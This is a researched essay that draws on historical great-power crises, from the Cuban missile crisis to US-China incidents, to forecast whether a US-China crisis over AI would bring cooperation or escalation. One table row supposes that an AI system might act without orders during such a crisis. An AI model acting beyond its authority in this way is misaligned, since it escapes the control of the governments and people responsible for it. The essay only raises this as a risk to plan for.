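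The evidence is strongest for the hotline. Both governments had proposed better links between leaders before the crisis, the Americans in April 1962 and the Soviets in July. As FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* explains, both proposals were part of draft treaties for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviets would not separate theirs from the rest of the programme. In December, the Americans proposed steps that the two sides could take together or one at a time. Six months later, Moscow signed the hotline agreement as a separate measure. The crisis seems to have persuaded both governments to act on an existing idea without waiting for the larger deal. Kennedy gave the reason in his June speech, saying a direct line would help avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis.

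The hotline could fix only some of those problems. It would have shortened the eleven-hour delay on 26 October, because the text would have gone straight to Washington. It would probably not have prevented Kennedy's mistake two days earlier, since Khrushchev had chosen to sound defiant while his ships were already turning round. But both governments valued the line enough to agree to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. Washington used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again in the 1973 war.

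### Why the test ban is a weaker case

Test-ban negotiations had been running on and off since 1958, four years before the crisis. One reason for them was public alarm about radioactive fallout, which was unrelated to Cuba and had grown after an American test accident in 1954. In a joint letter in April 1963 (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*), Kennedy and Macmillan reminded Khrushchev that they had corresponded about a treaty in February and March 1962, and described their promises of October 1962 as a renewal of that effort.

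The main obstacle, inspection on Soviet territory, was also the same before and after the crisis. In an April 1962 statement, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Letters* (1962), the American and British governments complained that Soviet negotiators had rejected any international inspection there. In December, after the crisis, Khrushchev returned to an old offer of two or three visits a year, which still wasn't enough. Kennedy's reply shows that Moscow had suggested the same number "some time ago".

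The negotiators never agreed on how many inspectors could visit the Soviet Union, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. Tests above ground were easier to detect from outside the country. During the crisis, an American plane collecting air samples to study Soviet tests strayed over Soviet territory, and Kennedy had to apologise. The treaty covered the tests that each side could check without the other's help, and both could go on developing new warheads underground. Kennedy had asked for a comprehensive ban in June, but in July he accepted a much narrower one.

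The timing fits a weaker claim, that the crisis brought the treaty forward. Fear alone does not seem to have been enough for a deal, since the talks stalled for months in the winter of 1962–63, when the memory was freshest, and revived only after Kennedy's speech and his promise on atmospheric tests. Kennedy also wanted a treaty because he thought it would help stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's warm letters after the crisis may not reliably show what he had learned from it, because his critics were attacking him for backing down and he had good reason to show that his retreat had made agreements possible.

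The crisis probably made a treaty in 1963 more likely, but it is hard to say by how much. Without the crisis, the two sides might have reached the same limited treaty a year or two later, or never reached one. There is a stronger case that the crisis led to the hotline, because it exposed a specific problem and within eight months the two governments had agreed to set up the hotline to deal with it.

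### The lesson Moscow drew

Soviet officials also drew a lesson about military strength from the crisis. In November 1962, Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov was negotiating the removal of Soviet bombers from Cuba when he told the American envoy John McCloy, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again!" Commentators treat the remark as a summary of the Soviet buildup that followed. At the time of the crisis, the United States had more than five times as many intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers as the Soviet Union and more than eight times as many intercontinental bombers. The Soviets reached numerical parity in strategic forces in about 1970 and kept building.

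One angry remark during a negotiation is weak evidence that the crisis caused a decade of military spending. Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, adds some support. Shevchenko remembered Kuznetsov, who was usually calm, saying something similar about humiliation. He also wrote that Soviet commanders had wanted a long and expensive programme to match the United States, not a quick fix like the missiles in Cuba. Such a programme would have ruined Khrushchev's promises of more consumer goods. After the crisis, by Shevchenko's account, the commanders won, and whenever anyone objected to the cost, somebody would ask, "Remember Cuba?"

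This account explains how a crisis that frightened Khrushchev could still lead to more missiles. Putting medium-range missiles in Cuba had been a cheap way to make up for a shortage of long-range ones. Once Kennedy had blocked this, the Soviet Union could either accept its inferiority or pay to build more long-range missiles, which would take longer.

But the crisis was not the only cause of the Soviet build-up, just as it was not the only cause of the test ban. American analysts found that Moscow had interrupted its ICBM programme in the summer and autumn of 1962, mainly for technical reasons. In the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they called 1962 a year of "reappraisal" in which Soviet planners apparently made important new decisions. Some of that rethinking must have begun before the crisis. Gorton (1980), in *The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972*,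 links the apparent decision to seek parity to a 1966 Communist Party congress, more than three years after the crisis. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* calls the loss of American superiority "probably inevitable" once ICBMs had made long-range nuclear weapons easier to field.

The Soviet Union was so far behind that it would probably have built more missiles anyway. The crisis gave advocates of a build-up an example that was hard to argue against, and it may have made the programme larger or faster. Roughly the same conclusion applies to the test ban, so it would be inconsistent to credit the crisis with the treaty but not with the build-up.

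Neither 1963 agreement limited the number of missiles, so the Soviet Union could sign both and still carry out its plan to catch up with the United States. A treaty that froze the American lead would have been much harder for Soviet leaders to accept.

### The lesson Washington drew

American officials were slow to notice the Soviet build-up. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) found no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, although it judged them far from willing to accept inferiority. Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers.

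Part of the mistake may have come from how the Americans remembered Cuba. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Kennedy's former advisers wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor, and that troops and ships near Cuba had made the difference. Khrushchev took the opposite view in his memoirs, saying the crisis had shown the importance of long-range missiles. If the Americans were right about why they had won, they had less reason to expect the Soviets to respond by building hundreds of missiles, but the Soviet response depended on what the Soviets believed.

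Some writers think Washington also learned to trust coercion. During the crisis, Kennedy increased the pressure step by step and Khrushchev gave way. In November 1964, Walt Rostow, a senior State Department planner, recommended sending troops to Vietnam and retaliating against the North with the same "determination and staying power" that the United States showed over Cuba. President Lyndon Johnson approved a campaign of gradually increasing bombing in February 1965. It was meant to persuade North Vietnam's leaders that the Americans would outlast them, but it failed. These writers describe the comparison with Cuba as one element in officials' thinking, not as the cause of the Vietnam War. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), an analysis published on the website of the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, says only that some officials "may have" seen the pressure on North Vietnam as a repeat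 of the missile crisis.

Khrushchev had received a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private one that it would remove its missiles from Turkey. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the early histories described a heroic president who made the Soviets back down. A leader who believes that incomplete version will expect threats to work without concessions, which makes the next crisis more dangerous.

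### What an AI crisis would need to have in common with it

The Cuban crisis led to both arms limits and a larger arms race, so a forecaster should not treat the two as mutually exclusive outcomes. The forecaster's assessment would also depend heavily on when it was made. In August 1963 the crisis looked like the start of détente, but by 1970 it looked more like the start of a Soviet drive for parity. The agreements were possible only because the crisis ended without a war. If Kennedy's odds were right, a crisis like this one would end in war between a third and half of the time, before anyone could negotiate a test ban.

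Several features of the Cuban case made agreement easier, and an AI crisis might lack many of them.

| What helped in 1962–63 | Would an AI crisis share it? |
|---|---|
| Both leaders feared the same disaster, which would have destroyed both countries | Doubtful. One government might fear AI itself while the other mainly fears losing the race |
| Photographs proved what the Soviet Union had done | Doubtful. Investigators might need weeks to tell an attack from an accident |
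| The Soviets could undo the act by taking the missiles home | Doubtful after a theft, because nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone; easier after a naval stand-off |
| Each leader could offer something at a bearable cost | Plausible. Washington could ease some chip controls, for instance |
| Two leaders controlled most of the forces involved | Partly. Private companies build the models, and an AI system might act without orders |
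| Officials had already worked on both agreements | Likely for an incident channel; doubtful for limits on AI development |
| Each side could detect most banned tests from outside | Doubtful. Checking how a rival trains its models would probably require access to its data centres |

Readers may underrate the second row. Kennedy's former advisers wrote in Time that "irrefutable evidence" of what the Soviets were doing heavily affected both the support of American allies and Moscow's readiness to draw back. The players in the RAND exercises on AI had no such evidence.

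The row about existing drafts also suggests that an AI crisis might add less than the Cuban crisis did, since Washington and Beijing already have plans for an incident channel. A serious scare might get them to staff it properly. The 1963 agreements left both sides free to build more missiles, so they are little help in judging whether a scare would also lead to limits on AI development.

Ferguson is more hopeful about such limits, arguing that the Soviets refused to discuss limits on their arsenals until they had caught up, whereas China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1962, and it chose to catch up. Ferguson's argument works only if Beijing believes, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, that catching up is impossible or would take too long to be safe. If China's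 leaders thought a few more years of chip production would close the gap, the Soviet example suggests they would welcome a hotline and keep building.

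## Across many cases, do great-power crises lead more often to cooperation or to escalation?

The Cuban missile crisis is a single case, and it is famous partly because it ended without a war. To estimate what usually follows a crisis, a forecaster needs a list that also includes the forgotten ones. The longest such list is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project's dataset. *Version 16* covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year, with a little over two states in crisis in each on average.

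Few of these crises were great-power confrontations. The dataset also includes a dispute between Honduras and Nicaragua over a postage stamp, which they settled by signing a pact in 1937. Averages from the full dataset mostly describe small and medium-sized states, so a forecaster has to adjust them before applying them to the United States and China.

### How the coders record an ending

Researchers at the International Crisis Behavior Project fill in one record for each crisis as a whole and another for each state in it. The project's codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003), lists several ways a crisis can end. The two sides may reach a formal agreement, a semi-formal one (such as an exchange of letters) or a tacit, unwritten understanding. One side may impose terms or end the crisis by acting alone, or the crisis may fade.

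The number of agreements is not a reliable measure of cooperation. A cease-fire counts as a formal agreement, so a crisis that kills thousands of people can be recorded as both a full-scale war and an agreement. The coders also record how the crisis stopped and leave out what the rivals signed afterwards. The hotline and the test ban came months after the Cuban crisis ended, so neither would count as its outcome.

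A separate entry records whether tension between the main adversaries rose or fell after the crisis. The coders record an escalation if the adversaries faced another crisis within five years, as Israel and Egypt did when their crisis of 1955–56 led into the Suez war. Otherwise they record a reduction, as with the United States and Panama after their 1964 dispute over flags. This is a weak test of détente, because two governments that stopped speaking and spent five years arming would pass it as long as neither provoked a new crisis.

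The coders also note whether each state was satisfied with the result, but totalling these judgments can mislead. Brecher and Wilkenfeld class the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 as "mostly satisfied" because the United States, Britain and France were content and only the Soviet Union was not. But it was the one state on the other side, and it started another crisis over Berlin in 1958.

An agreement and a lasting calm may have different causes. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) measured the two separately in a study of how outsiders help to end crises. Mediators who used rewards and threats had the strongest effect on whether the two sides reached a formal agreement, while those who mainly helped the sides communicate did the most for a lasting reduction in tension. No outsider could put much pressure on both the United States and China, so help with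 communication is more realistic in an AI crisis.

### How often crises turn violent

*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao 2026) uses the ICB data to calculate how violent crises since 1945 became. About a quarter involved no violence, about a third led only to minor clashes, about a quarter led to serious clashes, and 17% became full-scale wars. These rates vary greatly with how a crisis began and what leaders thought was at stake.

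| Crises since 1945 | Share reaching serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| All crises | About 42% |
| Began with a violent act, direct or indirect | About 61% |
| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | About 23% |
| Began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation | About 19% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their state's existence | About 69% |
| Leaders saw lower stakes | About 37% |

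Part of the gap between violent and nonviolent openings is probably automatic, since a crisis that opens with an invasion has already reached serious violence. The low figure for military moves is more surprising, because mobilisations and shows of force look alarming. About four in five of the crises that began with one stopped short of serious clashes.

None of these rows fits an AI crisis well. The ICB codebook has a separate category for changes in a state's surroundings, which includes intelligence reports and new weapons. A capability surprise would belong there, but Rao gives no rate for it. The theft of a model might count as a political act. The closest available figures for an AI crisis that begins without bloodshed are therefore those around 20%, which come mostly from disputes between states without nuclear weapons.

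The stakes row may be even less useful for nuclear powers. Across all states, violence is more common when leaders fear for their country's survival, but when both sides have nuclear weapons, that fear is also a reason to stop. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only a few times: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. The fighting in 1999 killed around a thousand soldiers, enough for some researchers to call it a war, but all three episodes stayed limited. The United States and China fought a much bigger war in Korea from 1950 to 1953, more than a decade before China tested a nuclear weapon. The 17% rate for full-scale war is therefore probably much too high for a US–China crisis today. It is impossible to say precisely how much too high, because there are so few cases that a single war would greatly change the estimate.

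These are also rates of violence, so they don't show how often rivals cooperated. A crisis without violence may have ended in a treaty or only in resentment. According to *Mediating International Crises*, half of the states in twentieth-century crises used violence, alone or with other methods. One violent side is enough to make a crisis violent, which helps explain why a larger share of crises, three-quarters of those since 1945, involved some fighting.

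### How often the same rivals meet again

*Do International Organizations Reduce the Risk of Crisis Recurrence?* (Bakaki 2018) cites ICB figures showing that almost half of all international crises since 1918 were recurrences, meaning that the same states had clashed before over the same issue. The five-year rule instead applies a time limit, whatever the issue. A forecaster asking whether Washington and Beijing will face a second AI crisis by 2032 needs a five-year figure, for which "almost half" is only a rough substitute.

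Every recurrence follows an earlier crisis, so if those earlier crises are also in the dataset, nearly half of all crises eventually led to another over the same issue. The chance is probably lower for two states in their first crisis, because a few pairs with repeated crises can account for much of the figure. For example, a pair with five linked crises adds four recurrences to the total, while a pair with only one crisis adds none.

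There is an old argument about why some pairs of states have repeated crises. The title of a 2002 article by Michael Colaresi and William Thompson, *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?*, names two possible explanations. The states' dispute may be dangerous enough to keep producing crises (a hot spot), or each crisis may make the next one more likely (a hot hand). The second term comes from basketball, where fans say that a player who has just scored several times has a hot hand and is more likely to score again. Preventing one crisis would also reduce the danger of later ones only if the second explanation is right.

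According to Bakaki, Colaresi and Thompson argue that past and future crises are linked because the original cause remains and keeps relations uneasy. Other scholars expect the opposite, because each confrontation teaches the two sides something about each other's strength and intentions, so they should misjudge each other less often. Both effects could easily occur together, since two governments might come to understand each other very well and still want the same island.

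Bakaki's own test covers pairs of states between 1950 and 2008. Pairs that belonged to more of the same international organisations had a lower risk of another crisis, and organisations with a security role made no more difference than the rest. States on better terms may join more organisations together, which could partly explain the link. If the effect is real, it comes more from regular contact than from any organisation's official purpose. In that case, an AI safety dialogue would help mainly by giving US and Chinese officials another reason to meet.

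### What leaders learn from losing

In *When Will They Ever Learn?*, the political scientist Russell Leng (1983) studied how six pairs of states of roughly equal military strength bargained through three successive crises each, 18 disputes in all. He expected leaders to believe that crises are won by showing power and resolve, and to judge their strategy by how the last crisis had turned out. He therefore expected a government that had succeeded to repeat its strategy, and one that had failed to decide it had been too soft and use more threats and force next time.

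The events supported the second part of this prediction, as states shifted significantly towards more coercive bargaining after an unsuccessful crisis. This is worrying for evenly matched rivals because one side's success is often the other's failure, which gives the loser a reason to be tougher while the winner has no reason to soften.

But the sample is small, with six pairs of states and only two transitions between crises for each pair. It also includes only pairs that had three crises in a row, which excludes any two governments that learned enough from their first crisis to avoid a second. Leng's cases therefore lean towards states that learned the wrong lesson or none.

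Leng's later book, *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises*, examines the rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. In the quarter-century after the Second World War, these produced twelve major crises and seven wars. Leng found that the lessons leaders drew most often led to tactics that increased hostility and made war more likely. But the Americans and Soviets never went to war with each other, and all seven wars came from the other two rivalries. Tougher bargaining evidently doesn't have to end in war, at least between states that can destroy each other.

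### What leaders learn from being frightened

Fear of nuclear war might teach a different lesson from defeat. Cohen (2017), in *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, argues that a state that gets nuclear weapons often becomes bolder at first and tries to coerce its neighbours or rivals. Its behaviour becomes more moderate with time, as leaders who have come close to disaster discover the dangers and learn how little they can gain from nuclear threats. They still value the weapons for protection.

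Cohen studies two states in depth, the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1962 and Pakistan from 1998 to 2002. Both fit the early part of the argument well. Khrushchev used nuclear threats over Suez, pressed the West over Berlin and then put missiles in Cuba. Pakistan sent troops across the Line of Control in Kashmir a year after its nuclear tests. Khrushchev started no comparable confrontation after Cuba, but events since the study fit the argument less well in Pakistan's case. India and Pakistan have had several serious crises since 2002, and in 2025 they attacked each other with missiles and drones.

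This could mean that Cohen is wrong about Pakistan, or that the lesson does not last. If restraint comes from a leader's own memory of being afraid, it may end when that leader leaves office. Kennedy died within thirteen months of the Cuban crisis, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him within two years. Their successors still had the hotline, but they had not led their countries through the crisis.

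Cohen and Leng measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Leng studies how hard a state bargains once it is in another crisis, while Cohen studies whether a frightened leader is willing to start one. Both can cite the Soviet Union as evidence, because after 1962 Moscow became more careful about provoking Washington but also built many missiles.

The difference still matters for a forecast about AI, because a president who learns that China has stolen a model would probably feel cheated, more like Leng's defeated governments than Cohen's frightened leaders. The crisis would produce Cohen's kind of restraint only if both leaders came to believe that their own next step might lead to catastrophe. Fear on only one side could make that side easier to coerce.

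### When a rivalry itself changes

Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz study whole rivalries, many of which last for decades. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000) and earlier work, they stress the role of political shocks: world wars, large shifts in power or territory, civil wars and the birth of new states. Most long rivalries began soon after such a shock, and most of those that ended also did so soon after one.

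That is weaker support than it looks for the idea that sudden events move rivals between war and peace. Shocks are common, so some changes will follow one by coincidence, especially if a researcher counts any change in the next decade. Many rivalries also continue unchanged through shocks. A shock seems to make change possible without determining its direction. The Second World War, for example, ended the rivalry between France and Germany and started the one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

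Most crises are also far too small to count as shocks. The Cuban missile crisis barely changed the distribution of power, and the superpowers remained rivals for another quarter of a century. By this standard, the theft of an AI model would be an episode within the US–China rivalry. The arrival of AGI could be a shock if it changed which country was stronger, and it might end or transform the rivalry with or without a crisis.

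### The sequels to 1969, 1979 and 1983

In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed two weeks later. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing's airport in September and border talks opened in October, but they produced no settlement for years, and both countries kept large armies on the border. The most important result of the crisis was an opening between China and the United States, which a study of only the two combatants would miss. Mao Zedong now had more to fear from Moscow than from Washington. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February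 1972. Nixon had argued in print as early as 1967 for ending China's isolation, so the fighting mainly gave Beijing a reason to accept what he already wanted.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. Within a month, President Jimmy Carter had asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, cut grain sales to the Soviet Union and threatened to boycott the Moscow Olympics. Détente was already failing by then, though historians often date its end to these weeks. The treaty was in trouble in the Senate, the superpowers had spent years backing opposite sides in African wars, and NATO had decided two weeks before the invasion to put new American missiles in Europe. The invasion did more harm to the chance of new agreements than to existing ones. Both governments largely kept to the SALT II limits until 1986, although the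 Senate never approved them, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow stayed open.

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces in Eastern Europe prepared nuclear-capable aircraft, though historians still disagree about how seriously leaders in Moscow feared a real attack. It is the codebook's example of a crisis that faded, since the danger passed when the exercise ended on 11 November. Twelve days later, the Soviets walked out of talks on medium-range missiles because new American ones had begun to arrive in West Germany. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished those missiles, in December 1987. President Ronald Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how much Soviet leaders feared an American attack, and this may have made him keener to negotiate. But Mikhail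 Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons, is at least as good an explanation for the treaty.

The Able Archer exercise also shows that rivals need not agree that they are in a crisis. Research listed by the International Crisis Behavior Project identified 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one state believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. States behaved differently in these crises than in two-sided ones. A government can hardly learn restraint from a danger it does not notice, and American officials took months to work out how Able Archer might have looked from Moscow. Something similar could happen if one country's routine AI test looked to the other like preparation for an attack.

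### What the count leaves out

The three cases and Cuba are a sample of only four, and they were not chosen at random. Adding every other great-power confrontation since 1945 would still leave a short list, with the same few governments appearing repeatedly. The cases also aren't independent. Leaders in 1983 knew about Cuba and had a hotline because of it, so the Cuban crisis helped shape the cases that researchers want to compare it with.

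Crisis datasets leave out rivals that managed their disputes well enough to avoid a crisis. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of a crisis, which requires a comparison with similar rivals that had none during the same years. Data on near crises help only a little, because those cases also begin with a perceived threat. The datasets also exclude any crisis that led to all-out nuclear war, since probably nobody would have survived to record it. Starting from famous treaties and looking back for the crises that preceded them adds another bias, which affects the calculations behind any forecast.

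The answer also depends on what counts as cooperation. If it means any agreement on weapons or emergency communication that the same two rivals sign within a year of the crisis, Cuba and Able Archer both qualify. Able Archer does so because the superpowers agreed in July 1984 to add a fax link to the hotline, although they had been negotiating this since before the exercise. If cooperation means a treaty to eliminate weapons, signed within five years of the crisis, Cuba no longer qualifies, because the test ban that followed it eliminated no weapons. The 1969 fighting counts as a failure under either definition, even though it helped to bring about one of the most important diplomatic openings of the century.

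### The first months and the following years

In the first few months after a crisis, nuclear powers have usually de-escalated without going on to cooperate. Fighting has been rare and has stayed limited, but the rivals have often suspended negotiations, imposed some punishment or returned to their previous hostility. Any agreement they do sign quickly tends to be modest, and officials have usually been working on it already.

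In the years after a crisis, the evidence points both ways. Rivals often face each other again, and Leng's work suggests that the side that lost will bargain harder when they do. Weapons programmes that a crisis helped to justify also take years to deliver, as the Soviet one did after Cuba, so a forecaster who stops watching after twelve months will miss much of the escalation. The largest agreements can be just as slow: Nixon reached Beijing almost three years after the fighting on the Ussuri, and the missile treaty took four years and a new Soviet leader. After such long gaps, it is difficult to say how much the crisis contributed to the escalation or the agreement.

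No reliable percentage exists for how often great-power crises lead to cooperation over the long run, and the evidence does not justify assuming that either cooperation or escalation is the usual result. A forecaster could instead assign separate probabilities to a new or better-staffed incident channel within a year, a binding limit on AI development within five years, and another US–China crisis within that five-year period. The improved channel and another crisis could easily both happen. The binding limit should start with a much lower probability than the channel, because even frightened superpowers have rarely given up weapons soon after a crisis.

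## What follows when one side is caught spying or the two militaries clash?

The odds of each of these outcomes depend partly on how the crisis starts. Exposed spying and military clashes both give leaders a foreign government to blame, so the public expects them to respond to a rival rather than deal with a shared danger. Such incidents have often interrupted talks between nuclear powers, sometimes for more than a year, and several affected which weapons the two sides built next.

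### A confession and the hydrogen bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the American atomic weapons laboratory, and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. He signed a confession in London on 27 January 1950. Four days later, President Harry Truman announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. The timing makes it look as though a spy scandal started the programme.

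Truman would probably have approved the hydrogen bomb even if Fuchs had admitted nothing. He had already been under pressure for months. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. By October, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Edward Teller was calling for a weapon 800 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, and Senator Brien McMahon was urging Truman to approve a crash programme. An essay from Oxford University Press adds that Truman learned of Fuchs's admission only days before he decided, after other bad news that included the Communist victory in China. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* gives the Soviet test, rather than Fuchs's spying, as the major impetus. Truman's final meeting with his advisers lasted about seven minutes, and the deciding question was whether the Soviets could build the weapon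 too.

The Soviet test started the programme, and the Fuchs spy scandal then made it bigger and faster. In January, Truman had told the Atomic Energy Commission only to "continue its work", as The New York Review of Books points out. The British then arrested Fuchs, and the story reached the newspapers. On 10 March, Truman ordered an all-out effort and new production facilities, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, leave open whether the case affected the January decision but say it definitely influenced the March one.

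The stolen hydrogen bomb design didn't work. Within months of Truman's first order, new calculations showed that it needed far more tritium, a scarce and expensive form of hydrogen, than Teller's group had assumed. Even if the bomb ignited, the reaction would probably have died out before spreading through the fuel. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". Russian documents released in the 1990s make this less certain, because Fuchs had also passed on an idea for compressing the fuel with radiation, which resembles part of the design that eventually worked. But nobody in Washington knew in March 1950 how useful the stolen secrets were, and the United States was expanding its own programme around the faulty design.

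Hirsch and Mathews also suggest that the Americans revealed more by hurrying than Fuchs's spying had. The first full test, in November 1952, spread debris in which a skilled laboratory could have found evidence of how the new design compressed its fuel. Soviet scientists later denied that they had managed to analyse it. Similarly, an AI company that responds to a theft by releasing its next model early gives rivals an earlier chance to copy its answers.

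### A spy plane and a failed summit

On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union, two weeks before President Dwight Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev and the British and French leaders in Paris. Washington said a weather plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody, and Eisenhower had to admit to the spying. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology and punishment for those responsible. Eisenhower said he had suspended the flights but refused to apologise, and the Soviet delegation left.

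Khrushchev also withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* says the strain contributed to the later collapse of disarmament talks. The historian George Herring judges that the affair ended any chance of substantive negotiations before the American election that November and left Berlin "more dangerous than ever" (quoted by Dickinson College, 2020). According to the State Department's historians, Khrushchev decided to wait for the next president, and he met Kennedy in Vienna 13 months after the Paris summit.

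It is less clear what the summit would have achieved. Western governments had little to offer Khrushchev on Berlin, so he may have expected to go home with nothing anyway. He also took care not to make things worse. On his way back from Paris, he stopped in East Berlin and said Berlin's future could wait. Separate talks on a nuclear test ban continued in Geneva.

American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union caused no crisis for almost four years. Soviet radar tracked them from 1956, and Moscow complained in diplomatic notes but did not tell its own public, partly because it could not shoot the planes down. The flights became a crisis only when Khrushchev could prove they had happened and Eisenhower's cover story had failed. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that a theft becomes public separately from the chance that it happens.

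Spying from above later made arms control easier. Satellites took over from the U-2, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance with the new missile agreements. Each had accepted that the other would keep watching. The theft of an AI model would be much harder to accept on those terms, because the thief could use the model as well as learn about it.

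### Five incidents between Washington and Beijing

In June 1995, Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited Cornell University, where he had studied. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, had expected Washington to refuse him a visa. It recalled its ambassador and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer, then fired more in March 1996, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in response. Nobody died. In January 1998, the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea, but the agreement set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. By then, China had also ordered Russian destroyers designed to attack carriers, so this crisis, like the Cuban one, led to both a safety agreement and a build-up.

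On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Clinton apologised and blamed a targeting error, an explanation many people in China did not believe. Crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights. Trade relations held up better, and in November the two governments agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization.

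The same month as the bombing, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on American nuclear warheads. Congress responded with a law that restricted what Chinese officers could see on military visits and created a new agency to run the weapons laboratories. A year later, it voted to make normal trade relations with China permanent.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. The maritime agreement was little help in the first hours, when the American ambassador struggled to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and the unauthorized landing, but did not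 accept blame for the collision. This time the Pentagon restricted military contacts.

After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles around the island in one of its largest shows of force there. It cancelled three military channels: calls between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime. Six months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had already postponed a trip to Beijing, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart on the day of the shooting. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels when they met in California in November 2023.

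| Incident | What stopped | When it resumed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's visit, June 1995 | US trip by China's defence minister | December 1996 | 18 months |
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | Military exchanges | January 2000 | 8 months |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Most military contacts | Maritime meeting in September 2001; senior defence talks in December 2002 | 5 to 20 months |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Three military channels | Agreement in November 2023 | 15 months |
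| Balloon, February 2023 | Blinken's trip to Beijing | June 2023 | 4 months |

In all five cases, one government broke off talks early on and resumed them months later. Cancelling a meeting is easy, visible and reversible, so it appeals to leaders who need to look angry without risking a fight. Beijing also tends to treat military talks as a sign of good relations, to be withheld when relations are bad, while American officials usually describe them as a safety measure. But the United States was the one that broke off talks in two of the cases.

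The number of deaths does not explain the length of the gaps. The five incidents killed four people, all Chinese. Three died in the embassy bombing, yet the bombing interrupted military exchanges for about half as long as Pelosi's visit, in which nobody died. The two incidents involving Taiwan caused two of the longest interruptions. Five cases are weak evidence at best, but they suggest that an AI incident linked to Taiwan, such as sabotage at a chip factory, would be worse for communication than a deadlier one elsewhere.

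A lack of channels can also make the next incident more likely. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China had suspended the maritime meetings for more than half of that time. The same hostility could explain both the intercepts and the suspension, so the count doesn't prove that meetings would have prevented any intercepts. Channels tend to reopen around a meeting between the two presidents, so the diplomatic calendar may be a better guide to when talks will resume than the seriousness of the incident.

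### When clashes led to rules

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 is the best example of clashes that led to lasting cooperation. Throughout the 1960s, American and Soviet warships cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at one another, while aircraft flew low over the decks. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing close to an American carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970.

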